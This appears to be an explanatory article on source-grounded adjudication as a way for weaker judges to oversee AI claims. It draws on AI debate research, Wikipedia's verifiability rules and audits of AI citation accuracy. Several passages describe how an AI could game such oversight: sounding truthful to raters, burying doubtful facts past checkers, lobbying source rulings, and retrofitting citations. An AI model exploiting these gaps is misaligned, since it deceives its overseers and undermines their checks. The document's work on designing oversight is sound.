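# Source-grounded adjudication for overseeing AI claims

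## What it means to judge a claim by its sources

In source-grounded adjudication, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides whether the cited sources support an AI system's claim, rather than directly deciding whether the claim is true. The term covers a family of designs rather than one published protocol. These designs draw on research into AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, and on Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors have settled disputes for two decades by checking what reliable sources have published.

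### The oversight problem

AI systems now make many claims that the people supervising them cannot check. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Such methods are needed from training onward, because developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The model is rewarded for whatever convinces the rater, and a more capable model will probably be better at convincing.

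Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems debate a question in a zero-sum game. Each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports, only the ability to assess the last point, which neither side can answer. The method depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for human judges.

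To test whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings. The judge can question the adviser, but nobody else involved knows what the adviser has left out.

Debate also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues observed that two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In their first experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image contained. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed one at a time. A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit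 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater picked the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the classifier chose between only two digits in the debate instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best.

A quotation serves the same purpose in a debate about text as a pixel does in a debate about an image. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes AI debaters who argue for and against factual claims and cite reference sources. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) goes further with ScamCourt, a system in which a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a video is a scam. Software marks a text quotation as verified only if it appears as one unbroken passage in the source it names, and a judge then decides whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. ScamCourt is only partly source-grounded,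 because its judge still rules on whether the video is a scam, while a fully source-grounded judge would rule only on what the sources support.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors faced a version of this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. They are mostly strangers who have to agree on a text, and they often cannot confirm one another's expertise. Their solution was to require verifiability, which means that a reader can check a claim against a published source that supports it. An older version of the policy, quoted in The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, read, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". Editors later moved that phrase to a footnote. As of April 2024, the policy required that other people "can check that the information comes from a reliable source", and it still barred editors from adding anything unpublished, however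 sure they were that it was true.

Two details of the policy matter for AI oversight. The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores the material, so an editor who doubts a sentence does not have to show that it is false. The source must also directly support the sentence, which means the information appears explicitly in the source. Editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them.

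The system changes what people argue about. *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again* (Rhododendrites, 2025), an essay by a Wikipedia editor in the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes it as "moving the locus of dispute from truth itself to which sources to use", and to how editors use them. Source-grounded adjudication would make the same change for AI claims. A supervisor who cannot tell whether an AI system is right about a drug or a trial may still be able to tell whether the cited paper supports the claim.

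### Four questions about one claim

"The source backs it up" combines four separate questions: whether the quotation exists, whether the passage supports the claim, whether the source is admissible (allowed to count as evidence under the rules of the procedure), and whether the claim is true. The 2026 claim that AI-supported mammography cut cancers found between screenings by 12% shows how much the answers can differ. Doctors could read almost the same words in an AusDoc headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

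The study behind it is a Swedish trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

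Software can check whether the quotation exists. An AI system defending the claim could quote Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which contains the words "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" and gives the counts, 82 against 93. A search would find them. The same search would fail on the abstract of the trial paper, which does not contain "12%" but gives rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women and a ratio of 0.88, from which a reader can work out the 12%.

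It is harder to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Saying that AI "cut" these cancers means that it caused the drop. Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18, so their data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Their p value is 0.41, which means that if AI support made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 times in 100. They designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method is no more than a stated margin worse than the old one, rather than to show a reduction. The margin was 20%, and the method passed because the upper end of the interval falls just inside it. That result is useful because, as Lund University reports, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but it does not show a 12% cut in these cancers. A judge who saw only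 the sentence with the 12% would probably accept the claim, but should not accept it after seeing the confidence interval.

The rules about which sources are admissible can reverse the verdict on a claim. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, an article in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, wrote that the researchers had noted "significant decreases in interval breast cancer rates". In a trial report, "significant" means statistically significant, and the p value shows that the decrease was not. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, described the 12% decrease as "nonsignificant", and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, called the rate non-inferior rather than reduced. An advocate for the claim can still quote a real, published passage that fully supports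 it, and will succeed only if the rules let a trade report count against the trial it describes.

AI-supported reading may well reduce interval cancers, but the question remains open. In the same trial, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and catching more cancers at screening might be expected to leave fewer for later. A larger trial could confirm the claim. Until one does, the claim lacks support even if it is true. Having a respectable source doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, either.

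### From claim to verdict

A full procedure, assembled from these parts, would run as follows.

1. The claimant, an AI system or a person, fixes the wording of the claim and attaches at least one quotation, with its place in a source.
2. Software looks for the quotation in the source. If the exact words are not there, the quotation drops out and the claimant has to find another.
3. Someone other than the two sides decides whether the source is admissible, under rules that were in force before the dispute began.
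4. An opponent replies. It may quote the text around the claimant's passage, bring a rival source or object to the claimant's source. Its own quotations go through the same checks.
5. The two sides take turns until they reach a fixed limit or have nothing to add.
6. The judge reads the surviving quotations in context and gives one of three verdicts. "Supported" means that admissible sources back the claim as worded, and "contradicted" that they back its denial. In every other case, including silence and unresolved conflict between sources, the verdict is "not established".
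7. The judge publishes the verdict with the quotations and the reasons. Anyone who wants to reopen the case must bring a new admissible source or point to a specific error.

Once the trial paper is admitted and ranked above news reports about it, the verdict on the mammography claim is "not established" rather than "contradicted", because the trial did not show that the rate stayed the same. Small changes in wording can change the verdict. "The trial found a statistically significant fall in interval cancers" is contradicted, while "Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance" is supported. Because the claimant carries the burden of proof, an AI system is more likely to win if it writes the last version from the start.

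The burden also means that an opponent that needs only "not established" can try to win every case by insisting that the evidence is thin. Irving and colleagues saw the same danger in letting debaters plead ignorance, since a debate in which that plea always wins is useless. They wanted judges to reward the plea only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Similarly, the opponent here should have to identify the gap in the evidence, as it can by citing the confidence interval in the mammography case, and not merely assert that a gap exists.

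### The case for the design, and the main doubt

The best argument for judging a claim by its sources is that the judge has a smaller question to answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate the principle with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number that the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks (polynomial time) can verify only problems in the class NP when one system presents an answer with its evidence. If two systems debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems believed to be far harder. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not a forecast. The hope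 is that sources can similarly narrow a dispute about the effects of a screening programme to a dispute about one line of an abstract. The judge would still need to know what a confidence interval is, but not how to read a mammogram.

The design also leaves a public record. A judge's impression that one debater seemed more trustworthy is hard for anyone else to audit, but a stranger can recheck a verdict tied to a quotation years later. The Wikipedian defends Wikipedia's verifiability rule on related grounds. It argues that verifiability is achievable and that editors would have nothing firm to argue from without it, and it quotes a comparison with courts, which follow rules of evidence without disrespecting the truth. The design should also leave less room for private opinion. Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may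 change the judge's mind. Under this design, the judge would at least have to find a sentence in the sources that supports the falsehood.

One objection is that advocates will simply fight over sources instead. John Siracusa, the technology columnist whose criticisms The Wikipedian set out to answer, complained that Wikipedia's notions of a reliable source are "a foundation of sand", always shifting. Rhododendrites, who admires the system, concedes that arguments over sourcing are often fraught and that many accusations of bias against Wikipedia are really about its sources. People who distrust universities, science and the mainstream press will distrust an encyclopedia that summarises them, and would have the same reason to distrust an AI judge that relied on them. In the mammography case, a shrewd advocate would argue for admitting the trade article rather than dispute the confidence interval.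 If the advocate succeeded and the opponent failed to bring the trial paper, the judge could follow every step correctly and still return "supported".

Arguing about sources instead of individual claims could still be worthwhile. A ruling that a news report cannot override the study it describes applies to thousands of later claims, and people can make it before they know whom it will help. But because the ruling affects so many claims, a capable AI system trained to win would have every reason to concentrate its effort on influencing it. The gain therefore depends on source disputes being easier to judge fairly than the disputes they replace. They clearly are when the choice is between a trial and a trade article about it. When one side rejects the journals and newspapers themselves, it is much less clear what a judge could cite that both sides would accept.

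## Checking that a passage supports the claim

Someone has to check that a cited source supports the claim before anyone can argue over which sources should count. This takes four steps: splitting the answer into single claims, finding the passage each claim cites, confirming that the passage exists, and deciding whether it supports the claim. The last step is the hardest, but more goes wrong in the first three than one might expect.

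### Splitting the answer and finding the passage

AI answers, like encyclopedia articles, often pack several facts into one sentence. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, the public log of a project that tests AI models on existing Wikipedia citations, discusses a sentence saying that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher running the project counted four facts in it: the band signed with A&M, it did so in 1989, A&M is a major label, and Soundgarden was a grunge band that signed to a major label unusually early. A source could confirm any of these without mentioning the rest. The first fifty claims in the project's dataset contained 4.5 such facts on average.

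Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and used a language model to split them into claims. The model had to write one fact per claim and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone. Two people then checked its work on 100 summaries. Only 24 of its 1,379 claims were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody checks a missed fact, so it passes by default. A claimant could therefore get a doubtful detail past the judge by burying it in a long sentence.

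The next difficulty is getting hold of the source. The Wikimedia project began with 300 edits from December 2025 that appeared to add a citation. Only 251 yielded a claim paired with a web address, partly because some editors had cited books. Software could load 192 of those pages, and most of the others blocked the request. Some pages that did load had a paywall or only an abstract. The researcher estimated that nearly half of the citations dropped out before anyone could check whether they supported their claims. Many of them may do so, so a fair procedure should record "could not check" separately from "unsupported".

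A reader who has the document can quickly search it for the quoted words. Most AI search tools, however, cite a whole page, so the reader has to find the relevant lines. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on AI research agents, argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence and that checking it should take little effort. Requiring a quotation achieves much of this.

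### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support with a two-part test. A statement, s, is "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS, if the system supplies a set of passages, P, along with it, and a generic hearer is willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s", reading s as of the time when the system made it.

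In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a user, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, so the checker first uses the conversation to expand it into the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. The cited passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but an ordinary reader would accept "according to this passage, he was 25". The test therefore permits small inferences, but it doesn't fix how small they must be, because each evaluator chooses the level of confidence.

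The definition deliberately leaves out whether P is true or comes from a good source. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other measures, so their test suits a procedure with separate rulings on support and admissibility.

A yes-or-no test does not distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that never mentions it, but fact-verification datasets usually do. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, made by altering Wikipedia sentences, which annotators labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences they used as evidence. The labels correspond closely to the verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "not established" in the procedure described earlier.

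Xu and colleagues used five labels. "Clear" and "vague" both count as support, "ambiguous" means that the cited pages conflict, "incorrect" means that a page contradicts the claim, and "omitted" means that no page addresses it. One AI summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon. This was labeled "incorrect" because the cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another summary gave around 10:30 p.m. as the end time of the 2026 Oscars, but the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues labeled this "vague" and so counted it as support, though a judge who puts the burden of proof on the claimant probably should not.

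### Citation precision and recall

To score a whole answer, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

Citation recall = fully supported claims ÷ claims that need support

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

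N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their claim on their own. P is the number that support only part of their claim, counted only when the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs support, even obvious ones.

Take an invented answer about a bridge, with five claims and six citations, labelled A to F.

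| Claim | Citations | What the sources contain | Claim supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | The opening year | Yes | A |
| It is 210 metres long and has two lanes. | B, C | B has only the length, C only the lanes | Yes, jointly | B, C |
| Ada Holt designed it. | D | Holt "may have" designed it | No | None |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | E, F | E confirms the closure, F is about another bridge | Yes | E |
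| About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day. | None | Nothing cited | No | None |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Citations A and E each give full support alone, and B and C give it jointly, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is 63% here.

An answer can score well on recall and badly on precision, or the reverse. If it cited every page on the internet after each sentence, its recall would be high and its precision very low. If it made five claims, cited one well and left the other four uncited, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%. The scores also depend on how the checker splits the text into claims. Splitting the sentence about length and lanes into two claims raises recall from 3/5 to 4/6, though the answer has not changed.

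### How often current citations hold up

When Liu and colleagues had people check four AI search engines in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Those systems are now outdated, but there have since been at least three large audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Xu and colleagues examined. The share of supported claims in those audits ranges from 47% to 89%.

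Xu and colleagues report the highest figure. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 overviews and 98,020 checkable claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. The pages did not address another 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions from a standard test and found that the cited sources supported 67% of claims. In the later of its two rounds, in February 2026, 91% of overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that answers had become more accurate since October, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links had risen from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test contains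 errors and does not reflect what people search for.

The lowest and most recent figure is for health. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in mid-September 2026. Their software classified 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements they could check as supported by the cited pages. After correcting for the software's known errors, they estimated that 56.7% were supported. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

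The rules for checking probably explain more of the gap than the difficulty of the questions. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder than those of Xu and colleagues, but difficulty can't explain much, because support in their own data fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of every page cited anywhere in the overview, and accepted vague support. Counting vague support as a failure would have raised the unsupported share in their audit from 11.0% to 15.4%. Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that particular statement. Oumi looked only at the text fragments that Google's links highlighted.

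Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, have done no better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts attached to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced only one dead link in 2,159, yet just 48% of its citations supported their facts. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supporting citations from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

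Some of that failure may come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence that never had a source could count as a bad citation. More elaborate research does not always reduce citation accuracy. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested nine systems on 303 questions and found that 79% of GPT-5's citations were accurate in deep research mode, compared with 31% in ordinary web search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% from one benchmark and a best score of 65% for citation quality from another.

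A support rate therefore means little without the rule used to decide what counts as support. Even the more favorable rates would be a problem for a judge who puts the burden of proof on the claimant. Oumi's results imply that more than half of the overviews with a correct answer contained something that their sources did not support. A strict judge would have to reject those parts, even the true ones, until the systems learned to cite sources that support them.

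### How well people and software judge support

People agree fairly well on whether a passage supports a claim when they are trained to judge it. Rashkin and colleagues had nine full-time annotators judge chatbot answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of support judgements, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. The annotators in *FEVER* scored 0.68 on a similar scale, and crowd workers trained by Liu and colleagues agreed at least 82% of the time.

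Rashkin and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 89% of the time on both news summaries and one set of chatbot answers, but they matched the expert consensus 86% of the time on the summaries and 78% on the chatbot answers. Apparently they shared some habits of judgement that the experts did not. Adding more annotators with the same training would not remove errors caused by those habits.

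Automated checkers vary more. The language model that Xu and colleagues used matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims. Their two annotators also agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a kappa (another chance-corrected score) of 0.94. But the annotators read only the references that the model had already matched to each claim, which is easier than searching every page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.62 between a model's judgements and human ones on 100 items.

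Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open checker made by Oumi, and compared it with people on 100 statements. The two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people saw support where HallOumi did not. These counts are enough to reconstruct the correction from 47.1% to 56.7%. People judged 67 of the 100 statements supported, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those, or 76.1%. It also accepted 3 of the 33 that people rejected, or 9.1%. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

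0.471 = 0.761p + 0.091(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.567. Because the error rates come from only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Oumi's own check of its technology looked much better, with no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but it covered just 25 overviews that had answered correctly. Oumi's audit also used a newer version of the checker.

The Wikimedia project shows what a checker would face in practice. The researcher read the sources for 51 claims, all added by beginners with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the citations supported the whole claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest led to pages that were in other languages or did not load properly. The researcher expected citations across Wikipedia to support their claims much more often.

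A small open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B, then judged 37 of the project's claims. It was good at spotting unsupported claims but too strict with supported ones. In two of the five cases where it wrongly withheld full support, the software that cleaned the web page had removed the publication date. In two others, the model required proof of a minor detail, such as Sabrina Carpenter being American. The fifth was a borderline case about whether a few examples amount to "many".

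Wikimedia Phabricator records 78,460 edits in December 2025 that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor. Software that could process half of them would check about one a minute. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators eventually needed about 73 seconds to check a chatbot answer. At that speed, 40,000 checks would take around 800 hours a month, or roughly five people working full time. That is affordable for an important set of claims, but the annotators were given a short passage and did not have to find it themselves.

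For oversight, a strict checker is safer than a generous one, because a claimant whose citation is rejected can look for a better quotation, while a bad citation that gets through may never be checked again. None of these tests used claims designed to fool the checker, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how well a checker would do against an AI system that gains from winning.

### Fixed checks before judgement

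Much of this checking needs no language model. Ordinary software can check whether a link or document identifier works, whether the quoted words appear in the document, whether the title and date match the citation, and whether a registry lists the paper as retracted. It gives the same result every time. If it makes a mistake, an engineer can find the rule responsible, which is rarely possible when a language model misreads something.

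The fixed checks should therefore run first. They remove broken and invented citations, so the next model or person only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. A model asked to "verify this answer" might accept a citation because it looks familiar, or fill a gap in the source from its own memory. It may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. If a document will not load or its details conflict, the software should mark the citation as unresolved and send it to a person instead of guessing.

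The fixed checks are only preliminary, since a working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. Passing them should earn a system no credit on whether the passage supports the claim.

### Hard cases

Some claims need more than one passage. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), 16.82% of the claims in *FEVER* require more than one sentence of evidence, and 12.15% require evidence from different pages. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source lists the films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions.

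Liu and colleagues give credit for combining sources in this way, but this is close to the kind of combination that Wikipedia forbids. One Wikipedia editor wrote that future space missions may coat their walls with paint made from radiation-resistant fungi. The cited article discussed such paints in connection with space travel, but the Wikimedia researcher found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim unsupported. A workable rule might let the claimant combine passages only if it writes out the step that joins them, such as "add the three running times". The opponent could then challenge that step directly.

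A claim can easily lose its source's qualifications even when every name and number matches. A volunteer on the Wikimedia project recalled Wikipedia articles that stated as fact what their sources had hedged or attributed to someone. The mammography headline similarly reported a 12% fall without the confidence interval. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject any output that was misleadingly worded or lacked important context, even if only slight details had changed. They also told annotators to judge each summary as a whole, because two accurate sentences in the wrong order can give a false account of events.

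A checker has to read past the quotation to notice missing context. Google's overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The Miami Herald reports that one of the overview's three links led to a Facebook post with no opening date and another to a vague travel blog. The third led to a Wikipedia page that contained both 1986 and 1987. A judge who saw only the line with 1987 would have found the answer supported and missed the conflicting date elsewhere on the page. Yet designers have practical reasons to cut the text short. One tool in the Wikimedia discussion kept only the first 12,000 characters of a source, and Onweller and colleagues used 5,000 to test whether a page was relevant. An opponent who can quote the surrounding text can partly remedy this, since it only needs to find the one line that matters.

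The last difficulty is that a system may write its answer first and then look for matching pages, although readers tend to assume that it read its sources first. Agnoli and colleagues found signs of this. They scored the overviews for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians. These scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the overviews. An imprecise checker could hide a real relationship, but overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%), and that comparison does not depend on the checker. They could not tell whether Google's model had added citations afterwards, relied on what it learned in training, or used sources that were outdated or out of step with medical consensus.

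A citation added after the system has reached its answer can still support the claim, and a judge who rules only on support can ignore when the system found it. But such a citation is poor evidence of how the system reached its answer. A system that starts with a conclusion can also search until it finds a page that agrees and leave out the pages that don't. Checking the citation won't reveal the omitted pages, so the opponent needs to be able to run its own search.

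## Deciding which sources count

A claimant and an opponent that can both run searches will find whatever people have published on a question, and some of it will be false. If the claimant quotes a false page accurately, even a perfect support check returns "supported". Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which sources may count as evidence, and for which claims. Wikipedia's editors have argued over such decisions in public for years.

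### What makes a source reliable

The editors mostly look for signs that a publisher catches and corrects its own mistakes. Rhododendrites lists a reputation for accuracy, editorial oversight, published corrections, separation of fact from opinion, and independence from the subject. In a podcast interview, *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales puts particular weight on corrections. He says every publisher gets things wrong, so editors look at how it responds to its mistakes. These signs suit a judge without expertise, because someone who can't tell whether a story about a drug is true can still find out whether the newspaper prints corrections.

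A source's opinions do not disqualify it. Rhododendrites imagines two writers who agree that unicorns aren't real, one glad and the other sorry. Either could be a reliable source, and editors would prefer both to a writer who reports that unicorns exist.

A source's reliability also depends on the claim. A publisher's website is good evidence that a book exists, but poor evidence of its quality. A newspaper's reporters may be reliable on facts that its columnists get wrong. An AI oversight procedure should therefore approve a source separately for each type of claim.

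For scientific claims, Wikipedia's editors prefer reviews and textbooks to single studies, and they generally reject preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed. A good review should likewise outrank the one Swedish trial on whether AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancers, but the trial paper is the best source for what that trial found. The trade article that reported "significant decreases" was a secondary source, and it misreported the result. A procedure should therefore always admit the original document for claims about that document's contents. It would also need a more lenient rule on preprints than Wikipedia's, because researchers publish much of their work on AI that way.

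### The public list and its grades

Since 2018, Wikipedia editors have kept a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* to avoid repeating the same arguments about the same outlets. It summarises past discussions and links to them. It covers only sources that people have repeatedly disputed, so a source's absence doesn't indicate whether it is reliable. The list has five main grades.

| Grade | What it means for editors | Examples |
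|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts | The New York Times, The Daily Telegraph |
| Marginally reliable | It depends on the claim, or editors could not agree | National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may not use it, with narrow exceptions such as uncontroversial facts about itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats |
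| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it, usually because of spam or other abuse | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Many outlets have more than one grade. The technology site CNET has three, according to TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*. Wikipedia editors rate its articles from before October 2020 as generally reliable and record no consensus on the next two years. They rate everything as generally unreliable since November 2022, when CNET began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. The separate grades let editors keep citing two decades of sound reporting.

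Ratings also change. In 2010 Wikipedia editors judged Fox News biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for science and politics in 2020, settled on "marginally reliable" in 2022, and by June 2024 rated it generally unreliable on those subjects. John Siracusa's complaint that Wikipedia's idea of a reliable source rests on sand is partly fair, although a rating that could never change would be worse. An AI judge should at least record which version of the list it used for each verdict, so that people can find the verdicts that a later change affects.

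How strictly editors apply the list is less clear than the table suggests. Wales says deprecating a source doesn't ban it and only means preferring a better one. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page is stricter and generally prohibits citing such a source as a reference. Either way, the grade matters in practice. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation to a source fell by more than two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted it.

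### How editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks hate groups. Wikipedia editors rated it generally reliable after a discussion in 2020, noting that some of them considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. In early April 2024, after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and Israel's response, they opened a new discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard. One editor there described the ADL as "functionally a pro-Israeli advocacy group" that also worked on civil rights.

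Critics had to show that this made the ADL's published facts unreliable, since bias alone does not make a source unreliable. They pointed out that the ADL had changed its methods and begun counting some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also cited statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, that the ADL's own staff had criticised. Other editors defended the organisation on every topic. By June, about 120 people had taken part in the discussion. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* counts more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words.

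Experienced Wikipedia editors settle these questions by judging how well the arguments in a discussion fit policy, not by counting votes, and then write a closing statement. In this case, they found that the ADL remained generally reliable on topics unrelated to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but had become generally unreliable on the conflict itself. For antisemitism outside the context of Israel and Zionism, the list records its reliability as unclear, although the closing statement says that editors can "roughly" take it as reliable there.

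Greenblatt said that Wikipedia had "silenced" the ADL, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources. At the time, more than 1,200 articles cited the ADL.

The closers gave public reasons and narrowed the ruling to the subject on which critics had produced evidence. But editors could not decide whether the ADL had miscounted antisemitic incidents without some view of when a protest is antisemitic, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Moving an argument from claims to sources helps most when people can judge a source by its corrections or record of errors, and less when the alleged error is itself a contested judgement.

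### How much weight each view gets

Good sources often disagree. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should report what the various sources say and give each side "its due weight", which means space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not among the public or Wikipedia's editors. Wales offered a rough test in 2003. An editor should easily find a view held by most experts in standard reference works, and should easily be able to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view held by a tiny minority does not belong in a general article, even if an editor can prove it is true.

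AI oversight needs a similar rule. In the procedure described earlier, an unresolved conflict between sources leads to the verdict "not established". An opponent could therefore defeat almost any claim by finding one dissenting paper, unless the judge can weigh the sources and rule that a single dissent against several reviews leaves no real conflict.

However, weight is hard to judge from quotations. If each side quotes one paper, the judge sees one paper for each view, whether the literature is evenly split or divided fifty to one. The simplest remedy is to require the advocates to quote a review that describes the balance of opinion. Any bias in the pool of sources also skews the rule's results. If editors exclude most of the outlets that express a view, that view will seem to belong to a tiny minority and get almost no space. The dispute over who sets the list is therefore more serious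 than a dispute about any single outlet.

### How a pool goes bad

Outlets copy one another, so several reports may amount to one source. For example, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, which was first to report the ADL decision, said that Wikipedia now grouped the ADL with the National Enquirer, and USA Today and The Independent made similar comparisons. The Wikipedian calls this completely false, because the Enquirer is deprecated and the ADL is not. All three outlets misspelled the tabloid's name as the "National Inquirer", so the later reports probably took the comparison from the first. A claimant could have quoted all three accurately, and a judge who counted them separately would have been more confident in a mistake. Wikipedia's guideline already treats all reprints of a news agency's story as a single source.

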